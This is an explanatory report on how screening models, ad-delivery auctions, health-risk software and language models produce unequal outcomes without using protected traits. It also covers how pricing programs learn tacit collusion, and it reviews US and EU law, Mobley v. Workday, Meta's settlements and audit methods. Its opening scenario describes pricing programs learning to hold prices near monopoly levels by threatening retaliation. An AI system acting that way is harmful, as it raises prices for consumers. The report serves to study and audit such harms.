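# Discrimination and price collusion by AI systems that follow the rules, and what audits can detect

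## What the law forbids and what an audit examines

Companies use software to screen job applicants, decide who sees an advertisement and set prices. In many of these systems, a programmer chooses a goal and data, and a training procedure finds a decision rule that serves the goal. Sometimes that rule rejects one racial group more often than another or keeps prices above competitive levels, even though nobody asked for either result and the software followed every instruction. Regulators, researchers and the companies themselves look for such results with audits, which are structured checks of a system against a stated standard. The standards come mostly from discrimination law and competition law.

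A simplified hiring case shows the first problem. An employer deletes the race column from ten years of hiring records and trains a model on the rest. Most past hires came from a certain group of colleges, so the model learns to favour those colleges and passes 40% of their graduates to an interview, compared with 10% of other applicants. Of the white applicants, 70% attended one of these colleges, compared with 30% of the Black applicants. If the groups are otherwise alike, the model passes 31% of white applicants and 19% of Black applicants, even though its data doesn't record anyone's race.

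The second case involves two firms that sell rival software subscriptions, where an extra subscriber costs nothing to serve. Each firm's monthly sales equal 120, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. When both charge $40, neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. That is the competitive price, which economists call the one-shot Nash equilibrium. A single owner of both firms would charge $60. Each firm hands its pricing to a program that observes the rival's public price and adjusts its own to raise profit. The owners never speak and the programs exchange no messages, but after many rounds both programs charge $55. A firm that dropped its price to $44 would earn $3,828 that month instead of $3,575, but neither program does this because each has learned that the other would respond by lowering its own price.

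Both results are emergent behaviour, meaning conduct that nobody specified and that arises from training, optimisation or interaction between systems. The hiring model learned its preference in training, from a pattern in old decisions. The high price came from interaction, since either program would have undercut a rival whose price never moved. Optimisation can also produce emergent behaviour, as when an advertising system set to buy the cheapest clicks shows a job advertisement mostly to men because advertising to women costs more. An engineer may have foreseen the result, but the term excludes a rule that somebody typed in, such as a filter that removes every applicant over forty.

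### Discrimination by intent and by effect

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on job discrimination, allows two kinds of claim. One is disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. The applicant has to prove that the trait played a part in the decision. An employer who picks a list of colleges in order to keep Black applicants out commits disparate treatment even if the list never mentions race. The employer in the example made no such choice, so this claim would probably fail.

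Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification, even if no one intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where a power company required diplomas and test scores for jobs in which neither predicted performance. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The applicant must identify a particular practice and show that it causes the disparity. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even if the employer proves this, the applicant still wins by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its need with less disparity.

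The hiring model would have difficulty passing this test. Black applicants pass its screen at 0.61 times the rate of white applicants, well below the 0.8 that US agencies use as a rule of thumb (the four-fifths rule). The employer would then have to show that the colleges matter for the job, but the model learned only that past recruiters liked them. Showing that the final hires were balanced would not help. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory stage of a selection process can be challenged even if the overall result is balanced. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) applies this holding to hiring software. Under a rule set by Congress, a court may also treat a whole process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis, which matters when the process is an opaque model.

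EU law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Parallel directives cover sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation in employment. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the employer. EU courts also treat some proxies (permitted inputs that carry information about a protected trait) as the trait itself. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because of her pregnancy is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. A college list is a much looser proxy and would normally fall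 under the indirect test.

### US enforcement since 2025

Title VII still contains the disparate-impact provision, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. That January, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, had withdrawn its 2023 guidance on hiring algorithms, as Chang recounts. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money.

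*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the Duane Morris lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes how the order affected people with open complaints. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close every disparate-impact investigation. One of them concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver who said that quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this affected women more. Cross sued the EEOC to reopen the case. In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing, without deciding whether the closures were lawful, and suggested that Cross could sue Amazon directly.

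The EEOC went further in 2026, voting to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). That autumn, a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule. On December 8, the commission voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, a collection that began in 1966 (NPR, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*). Those reports gave investigators a place to start, although they couldn't be used to compute selection rates because they count employees, not applicants.

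The executive order has not changed the number of federal lawsuits over AI. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that even before the order, the EEOC had never itself sued an employer over its use of AI. But applicants have lost the agency's investigations, its published guidance and its support in court.

A worker who files a charge and receives a right-to-sue letter from the EEOC can still bring a private disparate-impact suit, because an executive order cannot amend a statute, as Maatman and colleagues point out. State law provides a separate route, and a wider one in California, where regulations that took effect in October 2025 define an employer's "agent" to include anyone who performs a traditional function of the employer on its behalf, even when an automated system makes the decision. Some states and cities also require audits of hiring tools. But many applicants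 never learn that software screened them, which is one reason experts gave in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) for the small number of suits.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most far-reaching of these private suits is against Workday, a vendor of recruiting software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that use the software. Every application failed, often within minutes by his account. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that a company that takes over part of the hiring work is such an agent.

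In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, accepted that theory far enough to let the disparate-impact claims proceed, but she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She wrote that, on the facts alleged, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, whereas a simple tool would apply the employer's criteria by rote. Her example of a simple tool was a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by birth date and remove those over forty. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard Mobley had met as a low bar.

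Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 is the latest to address a vendor's liability. Workday had argued that under California law an agent can be liable only if its customer is. Lin disagreed, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. She also held that state law can reach Workday's conduct at its California headquarters even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere. And she let stand a disability claim in which a plaintiff alleges that hiring software can infer illness from proxies, namely medical leave or patterns that look like treatment and recovery. A later order, which Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists under July 6, denied Workday an immediate appeal on whether federal age law allows applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, and left the question of vendor liability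 unchanged.

These rulings establish that a vendor can be liable if it did what the plaintiffs allege. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate or that they rejected anyone, and Workday denies both. In filings of November 10, 2026, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed a class action on behalf of potentially millions of applicants and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argued that for most of them there is no evidence that an AI feature ever scored them. It added that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join such a suit because employers rejected or ignored them, so their accounts would look much the same whether or not the features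 changed anyone's chances. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

The agent theory is legally weakest on the question of control. An agent ordinarily acts under the direction of the person who hired it, and an employer cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules, let alone direct them. Chang answers that agency law requires only a right of control, which an employer keeps as long as it can switch a feature off, override a result or end the contract. Chang argues that liability should depend on how much weight the software's output carries, so a vendor whose recommendations recruiters almost never override is an agent, while one that supplies a searchable database is not. This distinction is sensible, but applying it depends on recruiters' habits, which differ from one employer to the next. Workday makes the same point in its own defence, arguing that recruiters at each company decide whom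 to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job. Chang also cites the agreement between Lin's orders, California's regulations and the plaintiffs' latest complaint as support, and calls the three drafters independent. The regulations and that complaint both came after Lin's 2024 order, so their agreement with it adds less support than Chang suggests.

### Why high prices alone are lawful

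Competition law has no counterpart to disparate impact for the two subscription sellers. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, all of which require an agreement between at least two parties. The agreement need not be written or spoken, and courts can infer it from circumstances, but similar prices alone are not enough. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement because each expects rivals to punish price cuts, as "not in itself unlawful". In *Twombly* (2007), it held that a complaint alleging only parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy cannot survive a motion to dismiss. Plaintiffs also need evidence that points towards an agreement, such as a meeting just before a price rise or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting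 alone.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is somewhat broader. It prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. The Court of Justice defined these in the *Dyestuffs* case of 1972 as coordination that knowingly substitutes practical cooperation for the risks of competition. A single exchange of pricing plans can be enough. But the court has also held that firms may adapt intelligently to their competitors' current and likely conduct. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), it held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only when nothing else plausibly explains them. Article 102 allows action against excessive prices, but only when a dominant firm charges them. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US rule on monopolies, does not prohibit high prices as such.

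This gap comes from an old argument about remedies. Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 1962 that a firm with few rivals cannot help taking their reactions into account, and that a court could hardly order it to set prices as if they did not exist. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that firms which hold prices up in this way have a real choice, and that a court could treat their conduct as an agreement reached through prices instead of words. Courts largely followed Turner. But Turner assumed that prices were set by human managers, whose thinking a court cannot rewrite. A pricing program is easier to change, which makes Posner's case stronger than it was in 1969, though someone would still have to specify what the program should do instead. The law applies differently when competitors delegate their pricing to the same software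 company, because their contracts with it may amount to an agreement.

### How a system can obey the rule and miss its purpose

The employer in the first case followed an input rule: do not use race. The effect of such a rule is easy to write down. Let *x* stand for everything the model receives about an applicant and *f*(*x*) for the share of applicants with that record whom it passes. The pass rate of a group *g* is then

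pass rate of *g* = Σ *f*(*x*) · P(*x* | *g*),

where the sum runs over all possible records and P(*x* | *g*) is the share of the group with record *x*. Deleting the race column keeps race out of *f*. It leaves P(*x* | *g*) as it was, and in the example that term carries the whole disparity: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 makes 31%, and 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 makes 19%.

Workday's public defence, given to Reuters in the Claims Journal report, is that its technology "looks only at job qualifications". This claim is about inputs, and it could be true even if pass rates differed between groups, because a qualification can also indicate race. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and the plaintiffs argue that the software could have used it as a sign of his race, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek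 Class Action* (2026).

A ban on communication leaves a similar gap. Each pricing program sets its next price from the public prices it has already observed. If both programs answer a price cut with a cut of their own, they create the threat of retaliation that holds a cartel together, even though no one has communicated it. A regulator could forbid sellers to watch each other's prices, but that would also prevent them from undercutting each other.

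Judging systems by outcomes instead can lead to the opposite error, flagging systems that do nothing wrong. A group may have a lower pass rate because fewer of its members hold a licence that the job requires, and a price may be high because of high costs or a shortage. Disparate-impact law addresses this through the business-necessity defence, which lets an employer justify the difference in pass rates. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so without one a firm does not have to justify its prices.

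### Kinds of audit

Some audits examine a system's design: its list of inputs, its training data, its code and the goal its developers set. In a price-fixing inquiry, they also examine contracts and emails. Such an audit would find a race column or an instruction to match a competitor, so it is well suited to detecting disparate treatment and explicit agreements. It would find little wrong in either of the opening cases. A trained model consists mostly of numbers, and reading them rarely reveals whom the model will reject.

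Other audits feed the system test cases and compare its answers. An auditor might submit the same résumé under two names, or cut one seller's price in a simulation and watch whether the other program retaliates. This requires only black-box access, which means being able to send inputs and see outputs. Because the auditor changes one thing at a time, they know what caused any difference in the answers. But these audits can miss problems that the chosen cases don't test for. For example, swapping names on a résumé would reveal nothing about the hiring model above, which ignores names and ranks by college.

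An audit of outcomes in use examines the system's decisions about real people, or the prices that real customers paid. It is the only kind of audit that measures disparate impact directly, and would detect it immediately in the hiring model. But the auditor needs each applicant's race, sex or age, which a system built to ignore those traits may never have recorded. To assess prices, the auditor must compare them with the competitive price, which has to be estimated from costs and demand. Outcomes also provide little evidence of what caused them.

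Audits also differ in who does them. A system's maker can see everything but has a stake in a good result. A customer, such as an employer that licenses a screening tool, has records of its own applicants but seldom the code. Outsiders include regulators, academics, hired auditors and the experts in a lawsuit, and their access ranges from full to none. In *Mobley* the evidence is spread among all of these groups. Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the plaintiffs may not see the test data, because Workday's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues report that the same order left the customers' applicant records with the customers, since Workday has no legal right to demand them. Workday told the court in November that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data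 the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it.

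## How systems that ignore race and sex still produce unequal results

In the opening hiring case, the college list stood in for race. Deleting the college column as well often helps less than an employer would expect, because other inputs carry the same information. Results can also be unequal because a model predicts the wrong quantity or because an auction decides who sees a job advertisement, and neither cause depends on the choice of inputs.

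### Proxies

Suppose a company's recruiters used to interview 40% of white applicants and 20% of equally qualified Black applicants. The company trains a model to predict those decisions, withholding applicants' race but including three facts that have no bearing on ability: whether an applicant attended one of certain colleges, lives in one of certain postcodes, and lists a certain sport on their résumé. Each fact is true of 70% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. Within each race, the three facts are unrelated to one another, and equal numbers of Black and white people apply.

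The recruiters ignored all three facts, but each one helps predict what the recruiters did because it changes the odds that an applicant is white. When all three are true, the odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, so 93% of such applicants are white. The model's best prediction for them is 0.93 × 40% + 0.07 × 20%, or about 39%. The same calculation gives the other scores.

| Facts true of the applicant | Share who are white | Model's score |
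|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 39% |
| 2 | 70% | 34% |
| 1 | 30% | 26% |
| 0 | 7% | 21% |

If the company now interviews the half of applicants with the highest scores, it interviews everyone with at least two of the facts, which is 78% of white applicants and 22% of Black applicants. The recruiters had interviewed Black applicants at half the white rate, but with the model the company interviews them at little more than a quarter of the white rate. The cutoff widens the gap because it turns small differences in score into a yes or a no.

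Deleting the college column leaves two facts, postcode and sport. If the company still interviews half of all applicants and chooses at random among those with tied scores, it interviews 70% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. Deleting the postcode as well does not change these rates, because sport alone produces them. With ten such facts, the rates would be 90% and 10%, and deleting any one fact would not change them. Real inputs overlap (people from the same postcode often attend the same colleges), so each adds less than it does in this example, but commercial models often have dozens or hundreds of inputs.

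Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in 2018 that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers made the tool neutral towards those terms, but they could not be sure that it would not sort applicants by sex in other ways, and the company eventually dropped the project.

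Facebook's Lookalike tool took a list of people from an advertiser and found other users who resembled them. After a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook offered a second version for housing, job and credit ads that excluded age, sex, postcode and several other traits as inputs. For *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues gave both versions the same lists, some deliberately skewed towards one group. The restricted version reproduced the skew in sex and age almost as strongly as the original. This is better evidence than Amazon's experience because the two versions ran side by side and differed mainly in the removed inputs.

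An input can act as a proxy for race or sex without any obvious connection to either. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined hiring models made by the vendor pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. The models received no demographic data and no obvious proxy such as a postcode. Yet 19 of the 64 gameplay measures differed significantly between men and women on one statistical test, and 30 did on another. The Dutch equality body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, warns employers that they are responsible for unlawful distinctions made by an algorithm, even if it selects on a criterion that seems innocent.

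An auditor who has data on race can check for hidden proxies by training a second model to predict race from the hiring model's inputs. If the second model does no better than chance, the inputs probably contain little that could stand in for race. If it does better, the hiring model could be using that information, but the auditor still has to find out whether it does. Deleting every input that helps predict race is rarely practical, because those inputs usually include experience, education and other things an employer has good reason to consider.

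### Choosing what to predict

A model can be accurate for every group and still treat one of them badly if it predicts the wrong thing. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined software that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict how much their care would cost the next year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%.

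The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, including diagnoses and laboratory results that let them measure illness separately from cost. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

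The software predicted costs about equally accurately for both races. But the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A model that predicts spending will therefore rate Black patients as healthier than equally ill white patients. An audit that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found nothing wrong.

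To isolate the effect of the prediction target, the researchers trained new models on the same inputs and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the models predicted cost, and 26.7% when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This is strong evidence that the target caused much of the disparity. A count of diagnosed conditions is also imperfect, though, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses.

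These figures describe one product in one hospital more than a decade ago. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, found the same bias, and worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new score reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. A 2024 federal rule required hospitals and insurers, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The duty to search doesn't cover tools without those inputs, though the rule's general ban on discrimination still applies to them.

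Employers also have to choose what their models predict, such as who was hired in the past, who received good reviews or who stayed for two years. Each of these records reflects somebody's earlier decisions. Pymetrics trained its models to recognise applicants who resembled a client's high-performing employees. If managers had rated men more generously than women, a model that predicted those ratings perfectly would favour men. Deleting inputs would not correct this, because the error is in the ratings the model learns from.

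### How an advertising auction chooses its audience

People can also miss out on a job because they never see the advertisement. When there is space for an ad on a user's screen, a platform such as Facebook holds an auction among the advertisers that want to reach that user. Roughly, it ranks the ads by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance that the user will click.

Suppose an employer offers $1 per click for an ad aimed at all adults. The platform predicts that 1.6% of men and 1.4% of women will click, so showing the ad is worth 1.6 cents for a man and 1.4 cents for a woman. If the best rival offer is always 1.5 cents, the employer wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, and only men see the ad. This can also happen when the predictions are equal, say 1.5% for both, if rivals offer 1.4 cents to reach a man and 1.6 cents to reach a woman. In practice,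 rival bids vary from moment to moment, so audiences skew male but include some women.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found evidence that competition between advertisers can skew an ad's audience by sex. They ran an ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and opened it to both sexes. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Low interest among women could not explain the gap, since the women who saw the ad were more likely than the men to click. They concluded that other advertisers, such as retailers, pay more to reach women, so an ad set to get the most from its budget reaches more men.

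In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) examined how Facebook's own predictions affect who sees an ad. They ran job ads at the same time, with identical target audiences and budgets, so all the ads faced the same competition. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. In another test, they made the pictures in their ads almost fully transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Facebook still showed stereotypically male pictures mostly to men and stereotypically female ones mostly to women. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been predicting relevance from the images themselves.

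Advertisers have found the skew hard to overcome. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying* reports that a construction workers' union bought ads featuring women in 2019, and cites ProPublica's finding that Facebook delivered construction job ads to men 87% of the time. Facebook had by then agreed to stop advertisers from targeting job ads by age or sex. In a complaint reported by Claims Journal, the group Real Women in Trucking credited the company with "meaningful steps" but said its algorithm had "replicated the same problem".

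Brookings reports that Meta, which owns Facebook, says it shows people the ads most relevant to them and that differences even out at scale. The relevance argument would be reasonable if ads for lumber jobs went to men because more men had the right experience. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested that possibility by pairing ads for jobs that require similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. One pair advertised delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are mostly women. On Facebook, women made up a larger share of the Instacart ad's audience. The researchers found the same kind of skew in ads for software engineers at two companies and for sales staff selling cars or jewellery, but none on LinkedIn.

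The paired design rules out qualifications as the explanation, but not interest, since women may prefer to drive for Instacart. Even if they do, a woman who would have applied to Domino's loses the chance to learn of the job. The effects on men and women also may not balance out, because male-dominated sectors tend to pay more, according to a statement quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*.

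### Meta's settlement and its correction system

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads and settled the case the same day. It was the department's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under that law, and agreed to retire the restricted version of its Lookalike tool. It also agreed to build a system that would correct the audience of a housing ad while the ad was running, under court oversight until June 2026. Meta said it would extend the system to job and credit ads in the United States.

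The Variance Reduction System, which Meta introduced in January 2023, compares the people who have seen an ad with everyone who was eligible to see it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but only 35% of the showings, the system adjusts the ad's bids so that the ad wins more auctions for women. Advertisers may not use sex or race, but Meta measures both to correct the skew. It knows most users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, adding random noise to protect privacy.

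Under the settlement, by the end of 2023 the difference between the eligible audience and the actual one had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system with real ads and found that it reduced these differences but raised the cost of reaching each person.

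They also criticised the settlement for counting showings rather than people reached. An ad shown once to each of 1,000 men and four times to each of 250 women would pass as balanced. A platform could also meet the target by showing an ad to fewer men without reaching more women. The researchers designed an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, which suggests that these drawbacks come from this particular system and its targets rather than from correction itself.

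### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

Two European equality bodies ruled against Meta in 2025. Both cases relied on experiments by Global Witness, a campaign group that bought Facebook ads with neutral wording and pictures for real vacancies in several countries. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men received 90.9% of the showings of ads for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women received 78.6% of those for jobs such as preschool teacher.

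On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (the College) held that these results created a presumption of indirect sex discrimination and that Meta had failed to rebut it. The institute treated the display of job ads as a service under Dutch equal treatment law. It held that companies offering such a service must monitor their algorithms for stereotyping and neutralise any they find, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, a summary by the complainants' law firm. A company can therefore breach this duty by failing to monitor its algorithm, even if it does not target ads by sex.

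France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on October 10 and gave Meta three months to correct the problem (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Meta said that it disagreed and was assessing its options. Unlike a court, neither body can force a company to comply. In October 2026, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, gave an account in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that mentioned no third ruling.

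Anadolu Ajansı notes that Meta disputed Dutch jurisdiction throughout the case. But Bannor said the company acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses sex, along with age, interests and location. The delivery system used sex even though the advertisers in these cases ignored it. Both bodies still called the discrimination indirect, a finding that doesn't require proof of how much weight the algorithm gave to sex. The Dutch institute did not find age discrimination, although Global Witness's data also showed differences between age groups.

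### Fairness constraints in training

Meta's system corrects unequal results as they appear. A developer can also try to prevent them before anyone uses the model by adding a fairness constraint, which is a limit on the difference between groups. Training then minimizes errors as usual, but only among models whose impact ratio is at least 0.8 for every group. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group.

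The developer needs data on race and sex to check the constraint, but the finished model doesn't receive either trait. This matters in US hiring because Title VII has prohibited employers since 1991 from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex. A constrained model applies one rule to everyone and gives less weight to inputs that distinguish the groups but add little accuracy.

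Pymetrics did this by searching through candidate models. It trained each one to distinguish 50 to 100 of a client's successful employees from a sample of other players, then applied it to a reference group of more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex. If any group's impact ratio fell below 0.8, the developers changed the combination of gameplay measures and tried again. When no model was both fair and accurate enough, they deployed none. Wilson and colleagues audited the system in 2020, and pymetrics paid their university for the work. They read the code and found that it worked as described. They also tried to get a biased model past the check by corrupting the employee data, but failed.

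But a constraint on the impact ratio that holds for the people on whom the developer checked it may not hold for a job's actual applicants. A group's pass rate is Σ *f*(*x*) · P(*x* | *g*). Training fixes the rule *f*, but the mix of applicants P(*x* | *g*) depends on who applies. Suppose a model passes 60% of people who play a game cautiously and 30% of the rest. In the reference group, 60% of white players and 40% of Black players are cautious, so the pass rates are 48% and 42%, and the impact ratio is 0.88. Among the applicants for a particular job, 80% of white players and 20% of Black players are cautious. The same model passes 54% and 36% of them, and the ratio drops to 0.67.

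Wilson and colleagues warned that the reference group may differ from the applicants for a new job, because it came from people who had applied to earlier clients and had chosen to answer a demographic survey. A model can also violate the constraint when the cutoff changes. The model the auditors tested in most detail met the 0.8 standard at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile, but pymetrics let clients set their own cutoffs. And a model that satisfies the constraint for women and for Black applicants separately can still violate it for Black women, a combination the audit did not cover.

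Pymetrics said it retested its models on real applicants after deployment and replaced those that failed. Even so, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that 10.6% of the testable positions fell short of the US standard for Black applicants. The study did not test whether a mismatch with the reference group was the reason.

### Real differences in qualifications

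Vendors and employers can rightly reply that unequal results sometimes reflect unequal qualifications. If a job requires an electrician's licence, and 50% of one group's applicants hold one compared with 30% of another's, a perfectly accurate system will pass the second group at 0.6 times the rate of the first. Raising that ratio to 0.8 would require passing unlicensed applicants or rejecting licensed ones. But you can't tell from selection rates alone whether a given disparity comes from a difference in qualifications.

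A common test compares people with the same qualifications, but it is informative only if the characteristic they share matters for the job. Among licensed electricians, the gap disappears. The same test would clear the model in the opening case, which passes 40% of white and 40% of Black graduates of the favoured colleges who apply. Showing that a characteristic matters requires separate evidence, for example that graduates of those colleges do better work than other employees hired for the same role.

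The evidence must also come from a measure that the disputed decisions did not influence. Obermeyer and colleagues had blood tests and diagnoses as well as bills, so they could show that cost was a poor guide to medical need. Supervisors' ratings are a weaker check on a hiring model, especially if the model learned from ratings by the same supervisors. Error counts, sales or a test of the work are usually better.

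Another approach is to look for an alternative model. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers can usually find several models that are about equally accurate but reject different people. If one of them has a much smaller racial gap in rejections, the job did not require the larger gap. Finding such a model is also relevant to the legal question of whether an employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because the developer may have tried too few models or inputs. Equal accuracy also means little if the target the models predict is biased.

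All of these comparisons lack data on rejected applicants, because an employer sees how well people work only if it hires them. If a model wrongly rejects good applicants from one group, the employer can't find the error in its performance records. It can fill part of the gap by giving a small random sample of rejected applicants a work test or interview, without telling the assessors what the model recommended. If the rejected Black applicants do better on the test than the rejected white applicants, the model has probably held Black applicants to a higher standard, although the averages can also differ because ability varies more in one group than in the other. Comparing only applicants whom the model scored just below the cutoff reduces this problem.

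## Bias in language models that make hiring decisions

The screening models described so far learned from records of past applicants or employees. An employer doesn't need such records to use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, because its developer has already trained it on a large amount of text. The employer can give it a job advertisement and a résumé and ask whether to interview the candidate. The model processes the whole résumé, including the name, and may treat two otherwise identical applications differently because one appears to come from a woman or a Black applicant. That is closer to disparate treatment than the college example was, even if nobody instructed the model to discriminate.

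### The paired-résumé test

The usual test for hiring bias comes from economists' studies of human recruiters. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious applications to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applications with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later team sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of about two percentage points in callback rates.

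With a language model, an auditor can show the same system both versions of an application. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only the white-named version passes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named version passes. Pairs that get the same answer cancel out, so

gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*.

If names make no difference on balance, *b* and *c* should be roughly equal. A standard check, McNemar's test, computes (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*). Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time.

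Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real postings for entry-level U.S. jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their names. The model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

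The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, passed only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points with a test value of about 186. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine results could be chance, given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, whereas ten of the 12 later models tested for sex favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

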